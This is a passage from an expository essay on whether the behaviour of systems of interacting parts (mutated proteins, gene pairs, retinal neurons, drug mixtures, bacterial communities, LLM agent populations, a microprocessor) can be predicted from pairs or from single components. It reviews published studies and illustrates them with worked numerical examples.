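Park and colleagues also allow for the limits of measurement. If a protein binds its target too weakly for the instruments to detect, a mutation that weakens binding further will seem to do nothing. They therefore add up the effects to get a score, s, and convert it into a predicted measurement with an S-shaped curve:

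measurement = L + (U − L) ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

L and U are the lowest and highest possible measurements. Suppose these are 0 and 1, and a mutation adds 2 to the score. In a protein with a starting score of −6, the mutation raises the measurement from 0.002 to 0.018. In a protein that starts at −2, it raises the measurement from 0.12 to 0.50. The mutation looks useless in the first protein and important in the second, even though it has the same effect on the score in both.

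With this curve, a model using only the effects of single amino acids had a median R² of 0.91 across the 20 data sets, when tested on variants left out of the fitting. Adding interactions between pairs raised the median to 0.96 and the lowest value to 0.92. Interactions among three amino acids added at most 0.04. Without the curve, the median for single effects was 0.59.

These impressive results don't show that single mutations predict combinations. Park and colleagues average each amino acid's effect over many combinations that have already been measured. When they instead used the single mutants of one natural protein to predict variants with more mutations, the median R² was below 0.2, and it stayed below 0.2 when they added that protein's measured double and triple mutants. They attribute this partly to peculiarities of the starting protein and partly to measurement errors, which accumulate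 as more measurements go into estimating each interaction.

A protein can follow simple rules that are hard to discover by changing it one mutation at a time. Excluding the three smallest data sets, Park and colleagues needed a random sample of between 0.2 and 25 per cent of the combinations to reach an R² of 0.9. For one antibody, 99 of the 65,536 variants were enough. For another with the same number of variants, they needed about 16,000, because 99.9 per cent of its variants did not measurably bind the target and so gave little information about how strong each effect was.

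The choice of method is still in dispute. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) argue in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* that the new method is equivalent to starting from a natural protein and using regression to fit the effects of its mutations to all the data. Park and colleagues reply in *Response to “Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple”* that this ignores how differently the two approaches describe the causes of a protein's behaviour. They also accept that starting from a natural protein makes sense for studying a few mutations in that protein. For example, average effects across thousands of other variants may not be much help to a doctor who wants to know what two mutations will do in a patient's virus.

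*One billion year old rules of protein stability revealed* (2025) describes similar evidence on whether proteins hold together, from experiments on SH3 domains, a family of small protein modules. Albert Escobedo, the study's first author, compares their stability to Lego rather than Jenga, because changing one brick rarely threatens the whole structure, and researchers can predict when it will.

### Can a high score hide large errors?

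R² depends on the total squared error across all the combinations, so a few terrible predictions may hardly affect it if the rest are good. Suppose a geneticist predicts the fitness of 1,000 double mutants from their single mutants, with these results.

| Double mutants | Number | Predicted fitness | Actual fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mutations mild | 500 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| At least one mutation harmful | 490 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
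| Both mild but lethal together | 10 | 0.9 | 0 |

The R² is 0.91, the same as the median for single amino-acid effects in the protein data. But the geneticist predicted that ten dead strains would be nearly as healthy as normal yeast. If only one strain had died, the R² would have been 0.99, even though she would still have missed the only interaction in the experiment.

Park and colleagues checked for this problem by looking for variants where their model with single and pairwise effects was wrong by more than a fifth of the measurement range. They found none in six data sets, and between 0.02 and 2 per cent of variants in the others. That is reassuring, although 2 per cent of 160,000 variants would be 3,200. Some of the errors could come from faulty measurements.

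Their check looked for interactions among three or more amino acids, since the model already included pairs. Pairwise interactions alone can matter a great deal. In a jellyfish green fluorescent protein, they explained 38 per cent of the variance in brightness. Five of the 13 positions studied surround the part of the protein that glows, and nine of the ten possible pairs among those five interact. When the four strongest interactions are all at their most favourable, the ratio of glowing to non-glowing protein is about 2,400 times higher.

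The mutations in the data sets also left most of each protein unchanged, so its overall shape probably stayed the same. Park and colleagues acknowledge that mutations that change the shape might interact in more complicated ways.

### Turning up two genes in human cells

In yeast, researchers usually measured only growth. In human cells, they can turn up two genes and measure the activity of thousands of others. Several groups have claimed that artificial neural networks can predict these results. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven such models. Five were foundation models, which had already been trained on gene activity from large numbers of cells and could be adapted to new tasks.

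The data came from a human cancer cell line in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The measurements covered 19,264 genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all 100 single changes and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this five times with different pairs held back, and scored the predictions on the 1,000 most active genes.

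They compared the models with two simple baselines that used no data on gene pairs. The additive baseline summed the effects of turning up each gene alone, using a logarithmic scale. The other baseline predicted that nothing would change.

All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. The result was the same with other sets of genes, and with a score that measures how well a model predicts the pattern of changes, regardless of their size. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also asked the models' developers to check the code. One group submitted a correction, but it made their model perform worse.

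Additive prediction cannot find interactions, however, because it assumes there are none. Each pair could affect each of the 1,000 genes unexpectedly, which gives 124,000 possible interactions. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035, or about 4 per cent. This is close to the figure for yeast, though the two studies defined interactions differently.

They sorted the interactions by how the actual change compared with the additive prediction. Suppose turning up one gene raises the activity of a third gene by 1 on the logarithmic scale, and turning up another raises it by 0.5. The additive prediction is 1.5. If the actual change is 0.9, the interaction is buffering, because the combined effect is weaker than predicted. If it is 2.2, the interaction is synergistic, because the effect is stronger. No combined change in the data went in the opposite direction to both separate effects, as a change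 of −0.3 would here. Buffering interactions were about four times as common as synergistic ones.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether the neural networks were good at finding interactions despite making larger errors overall. They looked at where each model's prediction differed most from the additive one. None of the models found interactions better than the baseline that predicts no change.

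A prediction of no change can find interactions because it differs from the additive prediction. In the example above, it gives 0 where the additive prediction is 1.5, which implies strong buffering. The difference is largest for genes whose separate effects add up to the largest change, and those genes are reasonable places to look for buffering. But a prediction of no change can never predict synergy. The neural networks rarely predicted synergy either, and they were usually wrong when they did.

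Some of the models behaved much like the baseline. Two haemoglobin genes kept appearing among the strongest predicted interactions. Turning up one gene at a time had strong effects on these two, but most of the models predicted almost no effect on them when the researchers turned up two genes together. For most genes, three models gave the same prediction whichever genes the researchers had turned up.

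This is a poor result for the models, but it doesn't show that interactions are unpredictable. The models had only 62 pairs to learn from in each round, and all the data in the study came from cancer cell lines. The researchers also predicted the effects of turning down single genes that a model had not seen changed. A simple linear model did best when it had already learned from similar experiments in another cell line. Data from experiments that change genes therefore seem more useful for this task than data from millions of undisturbed cells.

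### Did the models fail or did the scores?

Several other groups reached similar conclusions. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) report that a simple baseline beat the leading neural networks. *Systema* tested three established methods on ten data sets and found that averages did about as well. For a pair of genes, one of its baselines averages the two single-gene results instead of adding their effects. If the separate effects are 1 and 0.5, it predicts 0.75, half the additive prediction. That such a crude guess can compete raises doubts about how much the scores depend on predicting combinations correctly.

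Methods that score similarly well overall can still disagree about individual effects. *GPerturb* reports that its statistical model's predictions for two-gene changes correlated with the measurements about as well as those of GEARS, one of the neural networks that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested. But the methods sometimes disagreed on whether a particular change would raise or lower a gene's activity.

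The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that some newer comparisons have found measures on which neural-network foundation models do better than simple baselines, and that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing a measure to suit the intended use, which is sensible as long as researchers choose it before they see which model wins.

The Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition run by the Arc Institute, shows how much the choice matters. In 2025, more than 300 teams submitted final predictions of how human stem cells would respond when researchers reduced the activity of single genes. The organisers scored the predictions on how well they distinguished the effects of different genes, how well they identified the genes whose activity changed, and their average error.

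Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all the models did worse than the baseline on the last of these measures. The scoring did not penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two. One team showed that making all predicted changes larger could raise the score for telling effects apart. The winners combined a neural network with simple statistics from the training data, after finding that neural networks alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines.

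Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top*, the company's account of entering the competition, is more positive. It says that, with relevant data, models can predict certain effects nearly as accurately as a repeated laboratory experiment. But it argues for judging virtual cells by how well they perform in practical applications.

Each experiment in the 2025 competition changed only one gene, so the competition did not test interactions between genes. Its results showed that the models could not yet replace the experiments that measure the effects of single genes, which researchers need to know before they can add the effects of two.

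The next round, described in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), comes closer to testing interactions. Teams must predict what turning down a gene will do in six cell lines, without any examples of such changes in those cells. If a gene has a different effect in a new type of cell, the gene and its context interact, even though the experimenter changes only one gene. Teams will be judged on six measures instead of three, and the organisers plan to announce the winners in November 2026.

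Some papers still don't compare their predictions with the most informative baseline, which is simply adding up the mutations' separate effects. MULTI-evolve, another Arc Institute project, uses measurements of single and double mutants to predict how proteins with several mutations behave. According to a commentary on preLights, a site where scientists discuss new research, the paper doesn't make this comparison. Without it, accurate predictions could mean that the model has learned how mutations interact, or that the mutations hardly interact at all.

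### Typical pairs and exceptions

The results support the modest version of the claim, that predictions from isolated behaviour are wrong often enough to matter, but they also show that whether the errors matter depends on what someone wants to know. A geneticist who multiplies the separate effects of two random yeast genes will usually get their combined effect approximately right. If she wants to find out what an unknown gene does, the small minority of pairs that break the rule may be the most useful data.

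Exceptions matter in medicine too. Drugs called PARP inhibitors block a protein that helps to repair DNA. Most healthy cells can survive this, but tumour cells that have lost the repair gene BRCA1 or BRCA2 often cannot. A forecast that was right about 96 per cent of gene pairs would be little use for finding such drugs if it missed all the lethal pairs.

Rare interactions also become harder to avoid as mutations accumulate. Ten mutated genes form 45 pairs. If 4 per cent of pairs interact, a strain with all ten mutations will contain about two interacting pairs on average. Assuming that the pairs are independent, the chance that it contains none is about 16 per cent.

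The additive baseline is a problem for the strongest reading, which treats successful prediction as enough for understanding. It predicted the effects of changing pairs of genes better than seven neural networks did, but someone could use it without knowing what any of the genes do. A defender of that reading would also have to require correct predictions for pairs whose combined effect isn't the sum of their individual effects, and no method in the comparison predicted these well.

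Costanzo and colleagues measured the interactions in yeast first and used them to work out what IPA1 does, so their results don't show that people must be able to predict interactions before they understand anything.

They did find one way to predict many of the exceptions. Among pairs of essential genes whose proteins physically bind to each other, half had a negative interaction, about ten times the usual rate. But this prediction requires knowing which proteins bind to each other, which can't be learned from measuring how single mutants grow.

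## If every pair is known, can the larger group be predicted?

Geneticists have tested most pairs of yeast genes, but the same genes form about 36 billion triplets, far too many to test. Combinations of drugs and of bacterial species multiply in the same way, so biologists could save a lot of work if they could measure every pair and calculate the rest.

In some systems this is impossible. Suppose somebody sets the two switches of the staircase lamp by tossing a coin for each. Write 1 for a switch that is up or a lamp that is lit. The first switch, the second switch and the lamp are then always in one of four states, each a quarter of the time:

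000, 011, 101, 110

An observer who can see only two of the three at once will find all four combinations of those two equally common, as with two independent coin tosses. This is true for every pair, even though any two determine the third. If an electrician rewires the lamp to light when the switches match, the states become 001, 010, 100 and 111, but the four combinations in each pair remain equally common. They would also be equally common if the lamp ignored the switches and flickered at random, so no calculation from the pairs can distinguish these three lamps.

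Only experiments can show whether retinas or bacterial communities are like this, and what counts as knowing a pair varies between experiments. Neuroscientists record two neurons while the rest of the retina is still working, so the recordings reflect the influence of the other cells. Microbiologists often grow two species with no others present.

### Neurons in the retina

In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded from 40 cells in a salamander's retina. They divided time into short windows and, for each window, wrote 1 for every cell that fired and 0 for every cell that did not. A row of 40 digits then describes the group's state in that window, and more than a trillion rows are possible.

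Most pairs of cells were only weakly correlated. According to *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (2014), treating the cells as independent was a good approximation for many pairs but failed completely for the whole population.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that each cell normally has a 2 per cent chance of firing in a window, but that in one window in a hundred, something in the scene raises every cell's chance to 20 per cent. The correlation between any two cells is then about 0.015, which is easy to overlook. But any five cells all fire in the same window about 650 times as often as they would if they were independent.

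Schneidman and colleagues therefore built a model that reproduced how often each cell fired and how often each pair fired together, and was otherwise as random as possible. Physicists call this a pairwise maximum entropy model, entropy being a measure of randomness. The probability of a pattern is proportional to

e^(sum of h for each cell that fires + sum of J for each pair that fires together)

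with one number h for every cell and one number J for every pair. For ten cells, the model needs 55 numbers to predict how often each of 1,024 patterns will occur.

Correlations make the patterns less random, and so lower in entropy, than those of independent cells. In groups of ten cells, the pairwise model accounted for about 90 per cent of this reduction. For the staircase lamp, it would account for none. The two switches and the lamp have an entropy of 2 bits, but because every pair looks unrelated, the model predicts 3 bits, the same as for three unrelated coin tosses.

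But ten cells is a small group. Yasser Roudi, Sheila Nirenberg and Peter Latham showed in 2009 that a pairwise model fits any small enough group well, almost regardless of how the cells interact, because three cells hardly ever fire in the same short window. A good fit in such a group is therefore no evidence about larger ones. In 2014, Gašper Tkačik and others modelled up to 120 salamander cells and found that with 40 or more, they had to add a term for how many cells were firing at once. This is a fairly simple correction, considering that 40 cells form 9,880 triplets, each of which could have needed its own term.

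### Drug cocktails

In *Prediction of multidimensional drug dose responses based on measurements of drug pairs*, Zimmer, Katzir and colleagues (2016) treated human lung cancer cells with 512 combinations of three chemotherapy drugs (doxorubicin, taxol and cisplatin), using eight doses of each. The Bliss rule, which multiplies the drugs' separate effects, predicted cell survival badly, mainly because the drugs hindered one another. Taxol, for example, tends to keep cells out of the growth phase in which the other two drugs work best.

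They then tried a formula that other researchers had used successfully for antibiotics. If g stands for the fraction of cells that survive, the prediction for three drugs is

g(123) = g(12) × g(3) + g(13) × g(2) + g(23) × g(1) − 2 × g(1) × g(2) × g(3)

The predictions explained 60 per cent of the variance. Measurement error accounted for some of the rest, because each prediction uses six measurements and is affected by the errors in all of them.

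Zimmer and colleagues did better with a model in which each drug changes the effective dose of the others. One of their antibiotic mixtures contained salicylate, which makes bacteria pump other drugs out. From tests of salicylate with the antibiotic ofloxacin, they estimated that

effective dose of ofloxacin = true dose ÷ [1 + 7.2 × s ÷ (1 + s)]

where s is the effective dose of salicylate, as a multiple of the dose at which it has half its full effect. When s is 1, the bacteria respond as though more than three-quarters of the ofloxacin were missing. The model works out every drug's effective dose in this way and then multiplies the drugs' effects at those doses.

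The model has no terms for three drugs at once, but it explained 82 per cent of the variance for the three cancer drugs. It explained between 85 and 93 per cent for six triplets and two quadruplets of antibiotics, at 1,384 dose combinations. In the triplet containing salicylate and ofloxacin, the model explained 88 per cent of the variance, while the Bliss rule explained almost none.

Katzir, Cokol and colleagues later tested the model on mixtures of up to ten antibiotics and found that it still predicted bacterial growth accurately (*Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions*, 2019). Ten drugs at eight doses each can be combined in more than a billion ways, but the model needs only about ten measurements for each of the 45 pairs, plus the response to each drug alone.

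### Which bacteria survive together?

In *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, Friedman, Higgins and Gore (2017) worked with eight species of soil bacteria. They mixed the species, let them grow for 48 hours, diluted the culture 1,500-fold in fresh medium and repeated this for five cycles. Then they grew the survivors on plates, where each species forms recognisable colonies.

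They proposed that species that all coexist in pairs will survive together, and that a species that dies out in a pair with any of those survivors will also die out in the larger group. This simple rule predicted survival in groups of three with about 90 per cent accuracy. Knowing how fast each species grew by itself was much less useful. Fast growers won more often, but even when two species grew at very different rates, the slower one was about as likely to coexist with the faster one as to be eliminated by it.

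Of the 56 possible trios listed in the study's supplementary material, one had different survivors depending on which species was most common at the start. Two others gave different results when the researchers repeated them, probably because the bacteria evolved during the experiment. A standard population model, fitted to how pairs grew over time, predicted survival no better than the simple rule.

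Results from pairs were not enough to predict the outcome in groups of seven or eight species. Friedman and colleagues also needed the results of the three-species contests to get back to about 90 per cent accuracy. This was a small test, because eight species can form only nine groups of those sizes.

Several later experiments supported the rule in small groups. *Interspecies bacterial competition regulates community assembly in the C. elegans intestine* reports that results from pairs of species predicted the outcomes of 20 three-species mixtures in worm guts, while results from single species did not. In *Community composition of microbial microcosms follows simple assembly rules at evolutionary timescales*, Meroz, Tovi and colleagues (2021) followed 87 communities of two or three species for about 400 generations. Most communities changed as the bacteria evolved, but the changes in trios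 were consistent with those in pairs.

Predictions from pairs can also fail in small groups. In *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion*, the results for pairs failed to predict the outcome of 8 out of 36 three-species cultures. In all eight, yeast survived when it was predicted to die out. Hogle (2025) examines further exceptions in *Violation of the pairwise assembly rule in 3 and 4-member communities*. In his notebook, he counts two species as coexisting if each makes up more than 1 per cent of the culture after eight 48-hour cycles, so a different cut-off could change which predictions count as failures.

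Chang, Bajić and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities*, started with 12 whole communities whose members already lived together stably in the laboratory. They separated the species and ran hundreds of contests between pairs under the same conditions. In most contests, one species eliminated the other.

Chang and colleagues found a hierarchy among the species in such communities. If A beat B and B beat C, then A usually beat C as well. One traditional explanation for these communities is instead that species compete as in rock, paper, scissors, with C beating A, so that none can win outright. CNB-CSIC's *Microbial communities are more than the sum of their parts*, an account from a Spanish research institute involved in the work, concludes that other members of the community keep the weaker competitors alive.

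The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. Many of Friedman's mixtures lost species, and every extinction that the rule predicted correctly counted in its favour. Chang's communities contained only survivors, so there were no extinctions for the rule to predict correctly, and each pairwise contest in which one species eliminated the other counted against it. Chang's result shows that the rule fails in communities like these, but the proportion of failures is not an error rate for bacterial mixtures in general.

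### Outcomes and strengths

The rule uses only the outcome of each pair. Three imaginary species show how much this leaves out. Each would reach an abundance of 1 by itself. C hinders A, and A hinders B, as follows:

A = 1 − 0.5 × C

B = 1 − 1.2 × A

C = 1

With only A and B present, A reaches 1 and B's equation gives −0.2, so B dies out. A and C coexist, and so do B and C. The rule therefore predicts that when all three are together, A and C will survive and B will die out. But C reduces A to 0.5, and B survives at 0.4.

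If C reduced A by only 0.1, every pair would still have the same outcome, but B would die out in the trio. Knowing only which pairs coexist is therefore not enough to tell the two communities apart. Someone who had measured the *strength* of each effect could predict both correctly, since no effect in either community involves more than two species.

In *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi (2026) found the same thing in simulations that began with 80 species. In their main model, species interacted only in pairs, with strengths chosen at random. When competition was strong and varied enough, most of the resulting stable communities contained at least one pair that could not have coexisted alone. In a community of ten species, such pairs could make up as much as 60 per cent of all pairs, close to the 60 to 70 per cent seen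 in some laboratory communities.

The simulations show that Chang's result does not require interactions among three or more species, though real bacteria may have those too. *Growth tradeoffs produce complex microbial communities on a single limiting resource* (Manhart and Shakhnovich, 2018) describes a different model, in which strains vary in how fast they grow and how long they take to start growing. In this model, a strain that beats each rival one-on-one can die out when it competes with all of them at once.

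### Three genes at a time

In 2018, Elena Kuzmin and colleagues extended the yeast experiments from two deleted genes to three. According to *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, which reanalyses their data, they measured 195,666 triplets and reported 3,196 negative interactions, about 1.6 per cent. In these cases, the triple mutant grew worse than predicted from the single and double mutants. Kuzmin's team calculated the prediction with the same formula that Zimmer and colleagues tried on cancer drugs, using growth in place of survival.

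*Highly Combinatorial Genetic Interaction Analysis Reveals a Multi-Drug Transporter Influence Network* cites an estimate that three-gene interactions in yeast outnumber two-gene ones by a hundred to one. This is less damaging to pairwise prediction than it sounds, because yeast has 2,000 times as many triplets as pairs. On this estimate, a random triplet is only about a twentieth as likely to interact as a random pair. Kuzmin and colleagues also found that three-gene interactions tended to be weaker than two-gene ones.

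Three-gene interactions become more common relative to pairwise ones as mutations accumulate, because the number of triplets grows faster than the number of pairs. On the same estimate, a strain with ten mutated genes has an average of 0.25 three-gene interactions among its 120 triplets, and about two pairwise interactions. At 62 mutated genes, the two would be equally common. Pairwise interactions can therefore be a good guide to most triple mutants but a poor guide to a strain with a hundred mutations.

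The number of triplets that count as interacting also depends on the formula used to predict the triple mutant's fitness. Suppose three single mutants each have a fitness of 0.9, and all three double mutants have a fitness of 0.5. The formula that Kuzmin and colleagues used predicts an impossible fitness of −0.108 for the triple mutant. If the triple mutant is dead, its fitness of 0 is higher than predicted, so it counts as a positive interaction. A fully multiplicative rule divides the product of the double mutants' fitness values by the product of the single mutants'. This predicts a fitness of 0.17, so the same dead strain counts as a negative interaction.

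### A bias that single agents did not show

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, created groups in which they could control every meeting. Each group usually had 24 agents, all copies of the same large language model. At each step, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent received a record of its last five games but no information about the rest of the group.

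With all four models tested, every agent in a group eventually used the same letter. With ten letters to choose from, three of the models reached agreement within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The experiment with two letters, Q and M, is the most useful here. An agent with no record had no clear preference. Llama 3.1, for example, chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 first choices, which is consistent with chance. Yet over 40 runs with each model, the groups favoured one letter, whereas luck alone would have split them about evenly between the two.

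The preference appeared once the agents had a record of earlier games. By its third game, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M about 56 per cent of the time. If it had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85 per cent of the time. When the two letters were swapped throughout that record, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. An agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen M in the first case as often as Q in the second.

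Ashery and colleagues conclude that the collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents, but this depends on how thoroughly someone tests the agents. With two letters and at most five remembered games, an agent can have only 1,365 different records. Testing it with an empty record covers just one of them, as testing a NAND gate with both inputs at 0 covers just one of four input combinations. A researcher could instead present every record to a single agent many times, measure how often it chose M, and then simulate a group without having observed one. With ten letters, though, there are more than ten billion possible records, which is too many to test.

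They also tested what share of a group had to always play the other letter to overturn an established one. With one model, 2 per cent was enough to replace the weaker letter, while with another, replacing the stronger one took 67 per cent. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter even without such agents.

The agents met at random, one pair at a time, and every group contained copies of only one model. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and the choice of letters had no consequences outside the game. Biases about people's gender or race might spread differently. Even in this game, some biases were present from the start. When given the whole alphabet, individual agents overwhelmingly chose A, and so did the groups.

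### Long chains and sudden thresholds

Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi offer a way to estimate when pairs will no longer predict the larger group well. One species affects another both directly and through chains of other species. Suppose each of 11 species reduces every other by 0.05 for each unit of its own abundance. The direct effects on any one species add up to 0.5, the effects through one intermediate species to 0.25, and those through two to 0.125, so long chains hardly matter. If each species reduces every other by 0.2, the totals are 2, 4 and 8, growing with every extra link.

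They call the general version of this growth factor collectivity. It rises with the number of species and the strength of their interactions. When it was well above 1 in their simulations, the direct effect of one species on another no longer predicted whether its overall effect was harmful. A strong competitor could help a species by suppressing that species' other enemies.

This limits reasoning from one link to the next, but it doesn't make prediction impossible. In the example with 11 species, the equations can be solved directly, and they show that each species settles at a third of its normal abundance. Survival can even be predicted correctly from the pairs, since every pair coexists. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi accept that a community can have high collectivity without containing incompatible pairs.

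They go too far in claiming that noise is not the source of the unpredictability. A computer can follow their model to its outcome if it has the exact interaction strengths and starting abundances, but nobody has exact strengths. In their own calculations for communities where errors were moderately amplified, an error of about 10 per cent in the measured interactions meant that only half of the groups predicted to coexist really would. Where the amplification was four times greater, only 15 per cent would.

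Prediction is usually easier when interactions are sparse, because there are fewer chains to follow. If each of the 11 species affected only two others, still by 0.2, the totals for chains of one, two and three links would be 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064. But sparse interactions also weaken competition overall, and in the simulations this made it easier for large communities to survive with many incompatible pairs.

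It also matters whether the outcome is an average or depends on crossing a threshold. *Linear Superposition and Prediction of Bacterial Promoter Activity Dynamics in Complex Conditions* describes an outcome that is an average. A promoter is a stretch of DNA that controls how strongly a cell uses a gene. When bacteria receive several nutrients or other supplements at once, a promoter's activity is a weighted average of its activity with each one alone, and the weights in pairs determine the weights in larger mixtures. For example, if supplement A counts three times as much as B or C in pairs, and B and C count equally, the weights for all three together are 60, 20 and 20 per cent. An average always lies between the values it combines, so a small error in the weights cannot make the prediction wildly wrong.

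The survival of a whole culture of cancer cells also varies smoothly, because it reflects the fates of a great many cells, whereas a species either survives or goes extinct. In the community of A, B and C, suppose that C reduces A by 0.15 but a researcher measures 0.18. She will predict an abundance of 0.016 for B when the true value is 0. Her prediction is very close to the true abundance, but it wrongly implies that B survives. The naming game has a threshold too, since a slight preference for one letter can end with every agent using it.

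Some effects appear only when more than two parts are combined, so testing pairs doesn't reveal them. Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014), in *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, traced an unusual form of yeast colony to variants at five places in the genome. Deleting the relevant gene at any one of the five made the trait disappear. If all five variants are necessary, introducing them two at a time into ordinary yeast would not produce the trait.

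In other cases, the same pair can have different outcomes. Lopes, Amor and Gore (2024), in *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability*, grew six species relevant to the human respiratory tract and found that the community could settle into four stable states, each dominated by a different species. Many of the pairs also had more than one possible outcome, depending on how much of each species was there at the start.

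## Do a wiring diagram and single lesions explain a brain or a chip?

Geneticists who delete two genes often don't know beforehand whether one affects the other. Neuroscientists hope to know in advance which neurons affect each other. They photograph thin layers of a brain and trace its neurons to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses through which they signal to one another. They also make lesions, destroying or silencing one component to see what the animal can no longer do.

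Nobody knows how a brain works well enough to check what these methods reveal about it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording therefore tried them on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understood. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version.

### Is there a Donkey Kong transistor?

Another team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected. A transistor is a switch that turns on or off in response to an electrical signal. A simulator can use the wiring and the rule for a single transistor to calculate the voltage on every wire while the chip runs a game. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each as a behaviour of an animal.

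Jonas and Kording lesioned one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors. Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, whatever the numbers are for. A lesion can stop one game and spare the others if only that game needs the circuit before its first frame. Similarly, a car that can't reverse is stuck in a garage if it went in forwards but can still drive away from a kerb, even though reverse gear isn't specific to garages. With three different games, a different set of transistors would probably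 have looked specific to one game.

The 1,565 lesions with no effect are also hard to interpret. One of these transistors might matter later in a game, or only when another has failed too. Jonas and Kording report only single lesions, and these transistors form more than 1.2 million pairs. Forcing a transistor to stay off might also have had different effects from forcing it to stay on. Researchers face a similar choice when they ablate parts of artificial neural networks.

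*Can a biologist fix a radio?*, by the biologist Lazebnik (2002), had made a similar point about molecular biology. As Jonas and Kording describe it, Lazebnik imagined biologists buying many identical radios, shooting metal particles at them and recording which damaged component went with which fault. He thought people understood a system when they could repair it.

A list of single faults would be some help with repairs, but not if two parts had failed. Suppose a radio is silent because two parts are broken, and either fault alone would silence it. The sound would return only after both parts were replaced.

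Jonas and Kording tried several other methods from neuroscience. Some transistors switched on most often when the last pixel drawn had a particular brightness, though the five examples they show had no direct role in setting that brightness. Pairs among 64 transistors were only weakly correlated, but the group as a whole behaved nothing like 64 independent switches, which is also true of neurons in a salamander's retina. They also tested whether past activity in one region helps to forecast activity in another. This method correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold a few numbers at a time, affect its accumulator, but in Pitfall it missed the effect in the other direction.

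Engineers describe the chip quite differently, and none of the methods led to their description. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs an operation such as addition, stores the result and moves on to the next instruction. The part that adds is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Yet the simulator could predict the result of any lesion or pair of lesions. Like the philosophers' oracle, it gives correct predictions without explaining them. Jonas and Kording had the simulator from the start and did not count its predictions as understanding. A student of computer architecture can't calculate thousands of voltages by hand but can predict roughly what a chip with a faulty adder will do.

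### Is a chip a fair stand-in for a brain?

One objection is that brains and processors are too different. Jonas and Kording list many of the differences themselves. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip over a few years. After an injury, other regions of a brain can sometimes take over.

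They reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It is deterministic, and researchers can break or record any part of it in simulation. If a method fails on the chip, they see little reason to expect it to do better on a brain.

Jonas and Kording's argument is good on randomness and missing data but weaker on lesions. The 6502 is a general-purpose processor, and the instructions that make Donkey Kong different from Pitfall are in the game's program, not in the chip, so a search for transistors specific to Donkey Kong was bound to fail. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammal's brain has far more functional specialisation than the processor, so a lesion might reveal more about a brain than about a chip.

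They also say that controlling which instructions the chip ran would have made the lesions more informative. If the chip had only been adding, for example, a failure would have pointed to the adder. Neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that uses only one kind of computation.

Even a correct label for a component might not explain much. *My definition of understanding*, by a researcher on fly brains, points out that it is much easier to build a system around a ready-made "face-detecting component" than to design a component that detects faces from pixels. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on gene activity in single cells, extends the chip example to gene regulation, where biologists have also collected a lot of data without a satisfying account of the mechanism.

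### Different circuits, same rhythm

Crabs and lobsters have a small group of neurons that produces a rhythm in part of the stomach. Three kinds of neuron, called PD, LP and PY, fire bursts one after another. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) models each kind as a single cell, with seven inhibitory synapses between the cells and nine electrical currents through each cell's membrane.

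In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder varied the strengths of the currents and synapses in a model of this circuit and found that many very different combinations produced nearly the same rhythm. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports a similar result for simplified circuits. All the circuits in one collection fired in the same order with similar timing, yet 7 of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94 per cent of the values allowed.

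According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022), this happens because a circuit has many more adjustable parts than its rhythm has features, so some changes in one part can compensate for changes in another.

Suppose the length of each cycle, in tenths of a second, equals the strength of one current times the strength of one synapse.

| | Current | Synapse | Cycle | Cycle after adding 1 to the current |
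|---|---|---|---|---|
| First animal | 2 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Second animal | 8 | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Average of the parts | 5 | 5 | 25 | 30 |

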